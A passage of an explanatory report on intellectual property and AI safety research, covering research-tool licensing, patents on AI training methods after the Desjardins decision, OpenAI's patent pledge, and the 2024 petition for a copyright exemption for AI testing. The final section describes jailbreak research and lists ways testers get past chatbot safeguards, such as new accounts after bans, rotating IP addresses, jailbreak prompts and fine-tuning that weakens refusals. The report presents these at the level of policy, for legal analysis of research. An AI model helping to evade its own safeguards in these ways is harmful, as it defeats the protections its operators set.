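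So DuPont did not release its methods openly. It gave up fees from academic researchers, who had paid it little, and kept the right to charge companies, which could pay. The builder of the safety tool in the worked example could do the same. If it charged the four rival developers 3.5 each and gave university groups the tool for free, it would collect 14 in fees on top of its own gain of 4, and each university group would gain 1. This depends on the ban on passing the tool on, because otherwise the developers could get it from a university. Start-ups would still go without the tool, since their use is commercial.

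The dispute continued after the agreements. The Associated Press article *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice* describes researchers complaining that DuPont still laid claim to drug discoveries made with almost any animal engineered to get cancer. DuPont and Harvard replied that such terms were typical of deals between industry and universities.

### What laboratories did with free access

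Scientists who create a new mouse publish an article describing it, and scientists who later use the mouse normally cite that article, so citations give a rough record of how much research each mouse has supported. Murray and colleagues measured how yearly citations to the articles on Cre-lox mice and OncoMice changed after the agreements. They then subtracted the change for knock-out mice and naturally occurring mutants, whose terms had stayed the same. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Any general growth in mouse research would appear in both groups and cancel out. The method also requires that laboratories had not postponed projects until the agreements arrived. Such postponement is unlikely because few people foresaw the agreements' timing or how far they would go.

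In the 2008 draft, citations to the affected mice rose by 21% relative to the others. The gain was 15% up to 2003 and 32% from 2004 to 2006, so it was not just a burst of delayed work. *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides by Aghion (2016), gives later estimates from a revised sample of 2,171 articles. The overall increase is 30%, with 47% for Cre-lox and 27% for the OncoMouse. Only 28 of the articles were about Cre-lox mice and 102 about OncoMice, so the gap between the two estimates is weak evidence of a real difference. When the analysis also allows the trend to change after the agreements, the immediate increase is only about 15%, but citations then grow about 5% a year faster than before.

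Most of the new work came from newcomers. In Aghion's figures, citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had rose by about 14%, an increase that could be due to chance. Articles with keywords that no earlier citation of that mouse had used rose by 26%, while articles with only familiar keywords did not increase. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) offers an explanation. A laboratory that already has the mouse can continue in its own specialty, but one with an unconventional idea from another field will be reluctant to pay a large upfront cost for an experiment that may lead nowhere.

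In a 2009 draft, Murray and colleagues report that Cre-lox mice gained citations in basic research journals, whereas OncoMice gained them in applied ones. Laboratories had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all. They could get OncoMice, but DuPont might make a claim if a project led towards a product. This difference is relevant to AI testing because it suggests that legal risk alone can deter researchers from using a tool they already have.

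Some of the extra citations may come from work that laboratories would otherwise have done with different mice, so 21% or 30% is probably too high an estimate of new research overall. The increase in variety would still have value, since scientists presumably switched because the newly available mice suited their questions better.

### Celera's two-year head start

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the whole human genetic sequence by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to do the same in three years. Both published draft sequences in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

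In the meantime Celera protected its data by contract. Anyone could look at the sequences or get them free on a DVD after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise them. Academics could publish research based on them, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the database, and universities and other non-profits paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Customers paid even though they knew the data would be free within two years.

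Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a working paper revised in 2013, followed the 1,682 genes that at first only Celera had sequenced, about 6% of all known genes. By 2009, an average of 1.2 publications had linked each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

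That comparison is unfair to Celera. The public project had first targeted genes that scientists already thought medically important, so Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. Williams dealt with this in several ways, including adjusting for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001 and following the same genes over time to see whether research picked up once they became public.

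She sums up the loss as 20 to 30%, but her separate estimates, which all show a loss, vary more widely depending on the outcome and the method. After the adjustment, Celera's genes were a little over a fifth less likely to be used in a diagnostic test and had 12 to 15% fewer publications. Following the same genes over time gives a loss of about 45% of average yearly publications.

The most convincing test compares Celera's genes only with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003. Earlier publications on the genes do not predict which were re-sequenced first, so the later group had about one more year of protection more or less by chance. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new publications each year, but years afterwards less was still known about what the later group's genes do. Williams could not rule out that each extra year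 of protection led to the permanent loss of a full year of research.

These terms did a lot of damage even though they seem mild and academic research was free. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Companies faced a version of the problem Arrow described. To negotiate a licence, a company had to reveal its idea for a test to Celera, which was developing genetic products itself and could copy the idea. If the company developed the test first, Celera could demand more because the company had already spent the money.

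### Why gene patents may be different

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison with unpatented genes would have made the effect of patents look better than it was, just as a simple comparison had made the effect of Celera's contracts look worse than it was. To avoid this bias, they matched the gene sequences claimed in US patent applications to later work on the same genes, and compared genes in granted and rejected applications. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others.

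Both results can be right, because the two kinds of protection work differently. Celera let people see its data only if they first agreed to its terms. Anyone can read a published patent application, and the patent owner has to notice an infringement and decide whether to sue, which is seldom worthwhile against a university laboratory. The studies also make different comparisons. Williams compared genes under Celera's terms with genes in the public domain. Sampat and Williams compared genes in patent applications that were granted with genes in applications that were not, so they measured the effect of the right to exclude without the restriction on access. For AI, this suggests that a test set behind a restrictive contract could hold back more research than a patented testing method. That is an inference from genes, however, and some individual patents may have blocked research even if the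 average effect was zero.

Patents hold back follow-on work in some fields. The US appeals court that hears patent cases assigns judges at random, and some judges are more willing than others to invalidate patents, so a patent's survival depends partly on chance. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used this randomness to estimate that invalidating a patent increases later citations to it by 50% on average. They found the effect in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The effect came entirely from small firms doing more follow-on work after large owners lost their patents.

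Gene patents are arguably closer to drug patents than to computer patents, which may help explain why they had so little effect. AI evaluation software belongs with computers, and if a large developer held a patent that small testing firms needed, it would fit the pattern in which Galasso and Schankerman found the most harm. But the 50% figure comes from patents that someone thought worth fighting over in an appeals court, so a typical patent probably blocks much less.

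### Whether anyone would have made the first tool

All these studies start from a tool that already exists. Murray and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to their 2009 draft that they did not deal with how to finance or reward the original discovery. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements had not reduced the creation of new engineered mice, but this is only weak evidence about the methods used to make them. Academic scientists create mice for their own research and get credit for publishing them. DuPont, by contrast, had invented Cre-lox more than ten years before the agreement, when it could still hope to charge everyone, and it kept its commercial rights afterwards.

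Celera's entry may have sped up sequencing enough to offset the research lost to its protection of genes. About one year of protection for 1,047 genes and two years for 635 adds up to roughly 2,300 gene-years. On Williams's most pessimistic reading, each gene-year meant a lost year of research. But after Celera entered the race, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought Celera was the reason. If competition made even half of the 27,882 known genes in Williams's data available two months sooner, the gain would also be about 2,300 gene-years. The public project might have sped up anyway, and Celera might have entered without hoping to sell its data. Williams therefore makes no claim about whether Celera's arrival was good or bad overall. She suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to make its data free, much like Kremer's patent buyouts, might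 have done better than the contracts.

The same trade-off can be put more generally. Suppose protection cuts follow-on research by a quarter, the middle of Williams's range. Let $p$ be the chance that someone makes the tool if they can protect it, and $q$ the chance if they must release it. Open release then leads to more follow-on research only if

$$q > 0.75\,p$$

If protection gives an 80% chance of getting the tool, open release has to give more than 60% to be the better choice. This comparison leaves out the direct benefits of using the tool, and nobody has measured either probability for AI safety tools. The two should be nearly equal when a grant pays for the tool in full, so the case for requiring open release is strong there. The case is weakest for a tool that a company would build only to sell.

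Mice and genes remain just as useful when more laboratories work on them, but once test questions are public, developers can train their models on them, which makes the scores a less reliable measure of safety. DuPont's arrangement, which allowed free research use but not passing the mice on to others, might suit such tests better than full release, provided the terms make clear whether a scientist can share the tests with her students.

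## Patents on AI training methods: the Desjardins decision and OpenAI's pledge

Patents on computer technology held back a good deal of later research, while those on human genes had little measurable effect. AI safety methods are closer to computer technology. But a patent can reward an inventor or obstruct a rival only after it is granted, and the US patent office has sometimes rejected AI training methods as mere mathematics.

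US law allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. The courts have added exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and they treat mathematics as an abstract idea. Training an AI model means adjusting its numerical settings, called parameters, until it does well at a task, so almost any description of a training method includes mathematics. An eligible invention must also be new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field, and the application must describe it well enough for others to use it.

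The Supreme Court applied the exception for abstract ideas to software in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice Corp. owned patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades, so that neither side would pay and then find that the other could not deliver. The Court considered this an old business idea and ruled that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Judges now ask whether a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner may forbid, are "directed to" an abstract idea. If so, they ask whether the claims add an inventive concept that amounts to significantly more than the idea.

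In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the federal appeals court for patent cases applied this test to machine learning. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to assign programmes to television stations. It conceded that it had not invented a new kind of machine learning, but argued that nobody had used it for this purpose before and that its models kept updating as new data came in. The court answered that all machine learning involves repeated training on data, and that applying a generic technique to a new field does not make it patentable. A patent on training a standard text classifier to spot questions about nerve agents would probably fail for the same reason. The court did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

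### DeepMind's claim

The application in *Desjardins* came from Google DeepMind and dealt with a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on one task and then on another often gets worse at the first, because the second round of training overwrites parameters that the first task needs. DeepMind's remedy is to estimate how much each parameter matters to the first task and make the important ones harder to change. The inventors and several colleagues published the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017). A model that has learned task A and is now learning task B minimises

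$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The first term, $L_B$, is the model's error on the new task. In the second term, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after the first task, A, $F_i$ is its estimated importance to task A, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect that task. The penalty for changing a parameter grows with its importance, so parameters that task A hardly used can change almost freely.

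Claim 1 of the application covers this method. It requires approximating a probability distribution over each parameter's possible values, using that distribution to measure the parameter's importance, and training on the second task with a penalty based on that importance.

In March 2025 the Patent Office's appeal board upheld an examiner's rejection of the claims as obvious, with one judge disagreeing. The board also added an objection that the claims covered an abstract idea. In September a review panel led by the Office's director removed the abstract-idea objection. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, Squires (2025) accepted that computing the distribution was mathematics, which DeepMind had not disputed, but based the decision on whether the claim as a whole put the mathematics to practical use.

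He concluded that it did because the application described a technical improvement and the claim reflected that improvement. According to the application, a model could learn new tasks while keeping its knowledge of old ones, and one model could replace several, which saved storage and made the system simpler. He singled out the claim's requirement to adjust the parameters for the second task "while protecting performance" on the first, which in his view changed how the model itself operates. He relied on *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), in which the appeals court held that software can improve a computer just as hardware can.

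Squires also argued on policy grounds that excluding AI inventions wholesale would endanger American leadership in the field. The board had treated any machine learning as an unpatentable algorithm running on generic computer parts. Squires wanted examiners to limit patents mainly through the requirements of novelty, non-obviousness and adequate description. Those requirements can be strict: the panel left the obviousness rejection of DeepMind's application in place, and DeepMind did not get a patent.

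His reasoning is weak at one point, because the phrase he relied on states a goal, and the steps that achieve it, the importance estimates and the penalty, are mathematics. In *SAP v. InvestPic* (2018), a case about statistical analysis of investments, the appeals court held that an advance lying entirely in the realm of abstract ideas cannot make a claim eligible. A court could take the same view of DeepMind's penalty. DeepMind's better argument is that its mathematics produces a trained model with abilities it would otherwise have lost, whereas InvestPic's produced only information about investments.

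### Safety methods under the same reasoning

The Patent Office made *Desjardins* precedential in November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) explained how examiners should apply it. They should first check that the application describes an improvement in enough detail for a skilled person to recognise it, since a bare assertion is not enough. Then they should check that the claim includes the steps that produce the improvement. It is much safer to claim a particular way of getting a result than the result itself.

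Businesses often fine-tune a developer's model, meaning they train it further for their own work, and this can weaken its refusal to help with dangerous requests. Suppose a start-up finds a way to prevent this. If its patent application claims "training a language model so that it still refuses dangerous requests after fine-tuning", it should expect a rejection because it has claimed only the result.

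The start-up could instead claim the steps of running a set of dangerous requests through the model, recording which internal signals accompany a refusal, and adding a penalty during fine-tuning whenever those signals weaken. If the application explains why this works and what it achieves, the claim is probably eligible under *Desjardins*, because the model keeps an ability that fine-tuning would have damaged. Showing that the method might save lives would not help the application, because the improvement has to be technical.

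Obviousness would then be the harder test. An examiner could cite Kirkpatrick and colleagues and argue that anyone who knew how to protect an old task would think of protecting refusals. The start-up would need to show that its choice of signals, or its way of measuring them, was more than a routine adaptation.

DeepMind's claim could have covered a safety method. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then train it to draft contracts. If the developer estimated each parameter's importance to refusals in the way the claim describes, then penalised changes to the parameters while training on contracts, it would carry out every step of claim 1. If the Office had granted the claim, DeepMind could have forbidden that use or charged for it, although the claim doesn't mention safety. A patent's scope depends on the steps its claims list, so a company can gain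 control over a safety technique while trying to make its models more capable.

Kim lists court decisions that upheld claims to virus scanning and to detecting suspicious activity on a network, which are good precedents for patenting filters that run alongside a model. He also cites an email-filtering patent that failed because its claims left out the features that were supposed to solve the problem. A patent on a filter for dangerous requests would need to claim a specific technique, and *Recentive* makes this even more important if the filter uses ordinary machine learning.

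Evaluations are the hardest to patent. A set of test questions is not a process or a machine. A method of asking the questions and counting the harmful answers does not change the model, and it mainly collects and analyses information, which American courts usually treat as abstract. The start-up might do better by claiming a training cycle in which the test results determine how the next round changes the model, but a firm that only tests other companies' models would not infringe that claim or benefit from owning it. Patents are therefore a more plausible reward for training methods and filters than for tests of whether they work.

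### The position in late 2026

*Desjardins* binds the Patent Office's examiners and appeal board but not the courts, so a court following *Alice* and *Recentive* could still invalidate a patent granted under it. Kim presented his changes as consistent with existing practice, but Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* calls the precedential ruling a material shift, and Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026) describes a "paradigm shift". The firms' description is more accurate for applicants who had been facing rejections as broad as the board's in *Desjardins*.

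A doubtful patent is an unreliable reward for safety research because a large developer can afford to challenge it, but it can still deter a small testing group that cannot pay for a lawsuit. When large owners lost their patents in court, the increase in follow-on research came from small firms.

European law starts from a similar exclusion. The European Patent Convention rules out mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and the European Patent Office looks for a technical purpose or implementation. Under its guidelines for examiners, the office accepts a neural network in a heart monitor that identifies irregular heartbeats, but not sorting documents solely by their textual content, which it treats as a linguistic purpose. A filter that sorts requests into dangerous and harmless ones by their wording looks similar, so it may be hard to patent. A tool that stops an attacker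 from taking over a computer through its chatbot has a better chance, since computer security is a technical field.

DeepMind's argument about saving storage would also be less likely to succeed in Europe. In decision T 702/20 (2022), an applicant argued that its neural network needed less storage because it had fewer connections than usual. The appeal board replied that this alone was not enough, because the smaller network was a different network and would not learn in the same way. An applicant has a better chance if it ties the method to a technical task and shows that the method performs that task well.

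American law gives inventors a year after they publish an invention to apply for a patent on it, but Europe generally does not. A safety researcher who posts a paper before filing can therefore usually no longer get a European patent on what it discloses. Filing first need not delay the paper by more than a few weeks, but it means paying a patent lawyer before anyone knows whether the method will matter.

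### Twenty years for methods that may last one

The economist William Nordhaus gave the standard analysis of patent term in *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969). A longer term raises the expected profit from inventing, so firms do more research, but everyone must wait longer to use the results at cost. Each added year encourages less research than the one before, partly because firms give little weight to distant profits, and at some point the extra invention is no longer worth the extra wait. Nordhaus's best term therefore depends on how strongly research responds to profit and how much use is lost to high prices, but the law gives AI methods, drugs and table-saw brakes the same 20 years from filing.

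For many AI methods the end of the term matters less than the beginning. Suppose the yearly value of using a method halves every $h$ years as better methods replace it, and that companies discount future income at 5% a year. The share of the method's total value that is still to come after $t$ years is

$$2^{-t/h}\,e^{-0.05t}$$

| Time for the method's yearly value to halve | Value still to come after 18 months | After 3 years | After 5 years |
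|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12% | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 year | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 5 years | 75% | 57% | 39% |

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing date, but the owner cannot sue until the patent is granted. If the grant takes three years, a method whose value halves every year will have lost seven-eighths of its value by then. In the United States, owners can sometimes collect a royalty for the period between publication and grant, but only from people who knew of the application, and if the granted claims are substantially the same as the published ones. They can also pay the Patent Office for faster examination, which aims for a decision within about a year.

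DeepMind's application went much more slowly. The company first filed in July 2016 and filed in the United States in January 2019, according to Rosa in *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI-Related Inventions*. More than nine years after the first filing, DeepMind still had no American patent on the method. By then the inventors had long since published it, and anyone could use it.

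Cutting the patent term to five years would make little difference to the inventor or the public when a method is short-lived, since few people want it by year six. A shorter term would matter for the few methods that last, such as training on human ratings and the transformer, the design behind most language models. Google applied for a patent on the transformer in 2018 and got it in 2019, so the patent will run until about 2038. A five-year term would have ended in 2023, just as a great many companies began building on the transformer. Google is not known to have sued anyone over the patent.

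Patents can give companies too little reason to do slow research, because much of the patent term may run out before they can sell the product. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied cancer drugs, which companies usually patent before they begin clinical trials. A trial can show within months whether a drug for advanced cancer helps patients live longer, but a trial of a drug for early cancer can take many years while the patent term runs out. The researchers found that companies ran far more trials on patients expected to die soon, and estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the shortfall in long-term research. They could not attribute the whole shortfall to patents, because companies may also be too impatient.

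Most AI safety methods need no approval and can be used the week they are finished, so the cancer result is more relevant to work on dangers that only future models will pose. A researcher who devises such a method today has to file early or risk losing the patent to someone else, and the 20-year patent term then starts before any customer needs the method. Patents therefore encourage this work the least, and AI companies also have the least commercial reason to do it.

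### Seeing inside a competitor's laboratory

A patent owner also has to find out who is using the method, which is harder with a training method than with a saw because there is much less to see. For example, to show that a developer had used DeepMind's claimed method, the owner would need evidence that the developer computed importance values and used them in a penalty. Neither would be apparent from a chatbot's answers. Even someone with the model's parameters could see only their final values, not which penalty kept them there. The owner can demand records during a lawsuit, but needs some plausible basis for suing first.

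Scientific papers and departing employees sometimes reveal a developer's training method, so a developer worried about patents has a reason to publish less about how it trains its models. Outside researchers would then lose information they need to judge whether the training is safe, and a patent system meant to reward disclosure would have discouraged it. Filters and other tools that customers run themselves are easier to inspect than training methods.

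An American patent on a method covers only work done in the United States, so a developer might avoid infringing it by training a model abroad and importing the model. The law forbids importing a product made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), a case about a patented way of screening possible drugs, the appeals court held that this rule applies to physical goods and not to information. A file of model parameters seems closer to information.

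University laboratories have little legal protection from patent suits, at least in the United States. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a university's research isn't exempt from infringement claims merely because it is nonprofit. Patent owners seldom sue universities, and that probably protects researchers more than the law does. An independent safety tester that publishes embarrassing results about a patent owner might not want to rely on the owner's restraint.

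### What the companies own

AI companies have not relied mainly on patents for protection. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by the American patent law firm MBHB, counted only 11 granted US patents for OpenAI, while Microsoft had obtained more than 1,800 in 2023 alone. Some applications would have been missing from public records, because they are normally published only after 18 months and applicants can ask the patent office not to publish them. MBHB thought that OpenAI protected its leading models mainly as trade secrets. The patent scholar Dennis Crouch made the same observation on his blog Patently-O, and found little serious technology in the applications he could see. One claims a system that uses a language model to edit text according to a user's instructions.

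Firms that sell patent data disagree about how many patents Anthropic has. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Report* (2025) counts 61 as of 23 September 2025, including 40 active grants and 12 active applications. GreyB counts 39, including 30 grants. Lumenci's count of 18 patent families, each covering one invention and its close variants, is a better guide to how many inventions Anthropic has protected. The larger totals include applications and may count the same invention more than once, because companies often file in several countries.

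Lumenci describes the filings as mainly about networking, software and computer systems, so they don't appear to be a collection of safety methods. It also says most were granted or published after 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. Any older ones probably came from other companies. Buying older patents would make sense for a young company that wanted to be able to countersue, but the counts alone don't show why Anthropic has them.

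The American security company HiddenLayer holds US patents on detecting attacks against machine-learning models, including hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot. HiddenLayer sells security software, so its customers pay to protect themselves. Patents should be most useful for this kind of safety work, because less of the benefit goes to outsiders.

Lawsuits over AI patents have been rare, and the known 2026 cases are not about safety methods. In July, the University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic over two patents on neural networks inspired by the brain. It wants damages and an order against further infringement, according to The Sociable's *University of Tennessee Patent Lawsuit Opens New Legal Front*. In October, Lidgett (2026) reported in *Anthropic Seeks To Dodge AI Patent Suit From U. of Tenn* that Anthropic had replied that the patents do not cover its Claude models.

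Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a Texas company, sued Anthropic on 12 November over patents on AI attention, according to Weld (2026), in *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. It also sued OpenAI. Antena 3's *Anthropic și OpenAI sunt date în judecată*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report, lists what Flinn says the two companies took from its five patents: reasoning, retrieval, memory, programming, autonomous operation and the handling of several kinds of media. Any customer can see that Claude and ChatGPT do these things, but it will be harder to prove that they do them in the patented way.

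The inventors behind Flinn's patents applied for them in 2015 and 2016, years before either chatbot existed. A particular training method may go out of date in months, but a broad claim can stay relevant through many changes of method, and then the full 20-year patent term matters a great deal.

### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is a defensive patent pledge, a public promise to assert patents only against those who attack first. The page is dated 4 February 2025, but critics were quoting the same wording in October 2024, so OpenAI left it unchanged after they objected. The promise is one sentence long, and nearly every part of it leaves OpenAI some freedom.

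OpenAI begins its pledge by promising to use its patents only "defensively". Crouch pointed out that OpenAI does not define the word. Suing a company that has already sued OpenAI is clearly defensive. A reader commented under Crouch's article that threatening to sue a company that asks OpenAI to pay for a licence might also qualify.

The promise lapses for anyone who threatens or asserts a claim or starts a proceeding, and OpenAI does not limit this to patent claims. On a literal reading, a newspaper suing over copyright would lose the pledge's protection, and a start-up that asked the Patent Office to cancel one of OpenAI's patents might lose it too. The next exception covers anyone who helps another party do these things against OpenAI, which could include a safety researcher who gave expert evidence for an injured user.

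The last exception, the broadest, covers anyone who engages in "activities that harm us or our users". MBHB argued that this could include competing with OpenAI, criticising it, however fairly, or selling a model that gives shared customers bad answers. On that reading, a researcher who published a way around ChatGPT's safeguards would be harming OpenAI, even if publication led to a fix. A court might well adopt a narrower meaning, such as fraud or hacking. But under this wording, a small testing group cannot be sure before it starts work that it will not be sued.

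MBHB also doubted that the pledge binds OpenAI at all. Nobody signs it or gives anything in exchange, OpenAI can change the page whenever it likes, and a company that buys the patents would probably not have to honour it. This doubt goes a little too far, because under American law a patent owner can lose the right to sue someone it misled into believing that it would not enforce the patent, if that person relied on this and would be harmed by enforcement. A developer that had built its product around OpenAI's promise could try that defence. The exceptions would make it difficult, because OpenAI could reply that they appear in the same sentence as the promise and the developer should have read them.

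The main court ruling on such promises comes from the dispute over COVID-19 vaccines. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its relevant patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic continued. In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to poorer countries, and later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech. The High Court in London ruled in 2024 that Moderna had been free to withdraw its promise, so Pfizer and BioNTech could not rely on it for what they did after the withdrawal. OpenAI's pledge looks even easier to withdraw, at least in England, because it doesn't specify a period as Moderna's did.

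IBM made a firmer commitment in 2005, when it promised not to assert 500 listed patents against open-source software. Crouch notes that IBM made the promise irrevocable. A developer that wanted others to use its safety methods could likewise list its patents, require any buyer of the patents to take on the promise, and withdraw the promise only from people who sue over patents. The developer would lose little revenue, since safety researchers would be paying it little anyway.

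There is a reasonable case for holding patents defensively. A company with none is an easy target for a competitor with thousands, but when two companies infringe each other's patents, both have reason not to sue. Patents give no such leverage over an opponent that makes no products. The Tennessee foundation licenses university research and Flinn appears to exist to hold its inventors' patents, so Anthropic and OpenAI have little to countersue them over. Instead of patenting its safety method to stop others from patenting it later, a company can publish it, which costs less and lets everyone use the method.

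### Patents and licences as safety rules

In *Leveraging IP for AI governance*, Schmit, Doerr and Wagner (2023) proposed using intellectual property to make AI developers behave more safely. Their plan combines copyleft, a kind of licence that lets people use and change a work if they release their own versions on the same terms, with the practice of acquiring patents in order to sue infringers. Owners of AI models and datasets would license them on ethical conditions, which would also apply to everything built from them. The owners would give a trusted organisation the right to enforce the licence, and it could do so flexibly, for example by going easier on companies that reported their own violations.

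This would help with enforcement, because a university that releases a dataset seldom has the money or the will to sue a large company. It would also work across borders to some extent without waiting for legislatures. But the trusted organisation would write and enforce rules for an industry without answering to voters, and it would need steady funding. The conditions would apply only to those who chose to use the licensed material.

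A company will accept a condition only if complying costs less than the material is worth to it. The safety tool in the earlier example was worth 4 to each developer. If its licence required safety work costing 5, no developer would take it, even for free. The owner would do better to attach no conditions and let everyone use the tool. An owner can impose stricter conditions only on something developers badly want, such as a method that makes models much more capable, but the large developers own many of those methods themselves or keep them secret.

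A more modest idea is a share-alike licence for safety. Anyone could use a safety tool for free, but whoever improved it would have to share the improvement on the same terms. This burdens a developer much less than a broad set of ethical rules, and might stop a company from improving a university's filter and keeping the new version to itself. Courts will enforce licences like this. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about software for model railways, the appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of a free licence can infringe copyright.

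Copyright protects a tool's code but not its method, so a developer that disliked a share-alike licence could write its own version of the tool. A patent would cover the method, but it would cost money to obtain and infringement would be hard to detect. Many share-alike licences also apply only when a company distributes its version, so they would not bind a developer that only runs the tool on its own servers. A duty to share would be harmful when an improvement is dual-use. A filter that recognises more nerve-agent recipes might contain more of them, so the licence would need an exception for dangerous information and somebody to decide when it applies.

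The most aggressive proposal is to buy patents on methods that make AI more capable and refuse to license them, in order to slow AI down. SawStop used its patents to exclude Bosch's saw, but it also made saws and went to a trade commission that can stop goods at the border. In ordinary courts, blocking an infringer has been harder since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), in which the Supreme Court ruled that patent owners have no automatic right to an injunction. A judge has to consider whether money would be adequate compensation and what the public interest requires. A charity that sold no AI and had bought its patents to keep them out of use would probably be awarded money rather than an injunction. The US government can also authorise its contractors to use any patent, and the owner can then only claim compensation.

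AI companies can afford to pay a lot. The Sociable reported that a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors in July 2026, and in October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. A set of patents strong enough to matter would be expensive, and the companies would ask the Patent Office to cancel each one. American patents would not cover training done abroad. The threat of lawsuits would also give every developer another reason to hide how it trains its models, including the parts that safety researchers most need to see.

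## Copyright law and the right to test AI: the 2024 petition for a research exemption

A company can keep its training methods secret, but anyone with an account can test how the finished model behaves. Testers often try to get past the model's safeguards, and some feared that American copyright law made this illegal. In 2023 they asked the government for an exemption.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wanted to stop piracy, but the ban also affects people with lawful purposes. For example, a professor who breaks a DVD's encryption to show a short clip in class needs an exemption.

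The Librarian of Congress reviews exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not interfere with lawful uses over the next three years.

A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing. If each attempt to trick a chatbot counted as one act, a study with 1,000 attempts could cost the researcher between $200,000 and $2.5 million. A court might count differently, but a university's lawyers would have to consider the possibility.

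### The petition and its evidence

The original petitioner, Jonathan Weiss, wanted an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), other supporters broadened the request to "trustworthiness" research, including research on discrimination, sexual images, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. These supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns to protect security researchers legally, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay hackers to report flaws. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but they doubted that it covered testing whether users could make a chatbot discriminate by race.

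A group of academics also supported the petition. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

A software trade group, a coalition of copyright owners, and the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the petition. No AI developer filed an objection in its own name. The disc organisations pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into players and televisions, so a loosely worded exemption might let people break the encryption on films. The copyright owners argued that the supporters had not identified any digital lock that blocked the research.

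The supporters' best evidence concerned suspended accounts. *MasterKey* (Deng et al., 2024) had tested jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a chatbot answer questions it would normally refuse. The Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreak attempts on its chatbot, Ernie, which was one reason the researchers left Ernie out of their main study and ran only a small experiment on it.

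The image service Midjourney twice banned the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted films. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who tried to infringe copyright. Boucher, a trust-and-safety researcher, wrote in support of the petition that a service had banned him for looking for similar problems.

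None of these people said that Section 1201 had stopped them. The burden of proof was on the supporters, so the opponents needed no evidence of their own. They argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to change.

### Why the Register refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with the opponents on this point. In October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Perlmutter considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law, but found that Section 1201 was not what prevented it.

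Her reasoning depended on how two definitions in the law applied to the techniques researchers had described. A measure "effectively controls access" if it normally requires a person to supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is a standard example. To "circumvent" a measure is to decrypt, avoid, disable or otherwise defeat it without the owner's authority.

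| Technique | Does it break Section 1201, in the Register's view? | Could the company still suspend the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Probably not, if the login details are valid | Yes |
| Pausing between requests to stay under a usage limit | Probably not | Unlikely |
| Switching internet addresses to get around a usage limit | Probably not | Yes |
| Jailbreak prompts | Probably not | Yes |
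| Further training that weakens a model's safeguards | Probably not | Yes |
| Breaking into the login system | Possibly | Yes |

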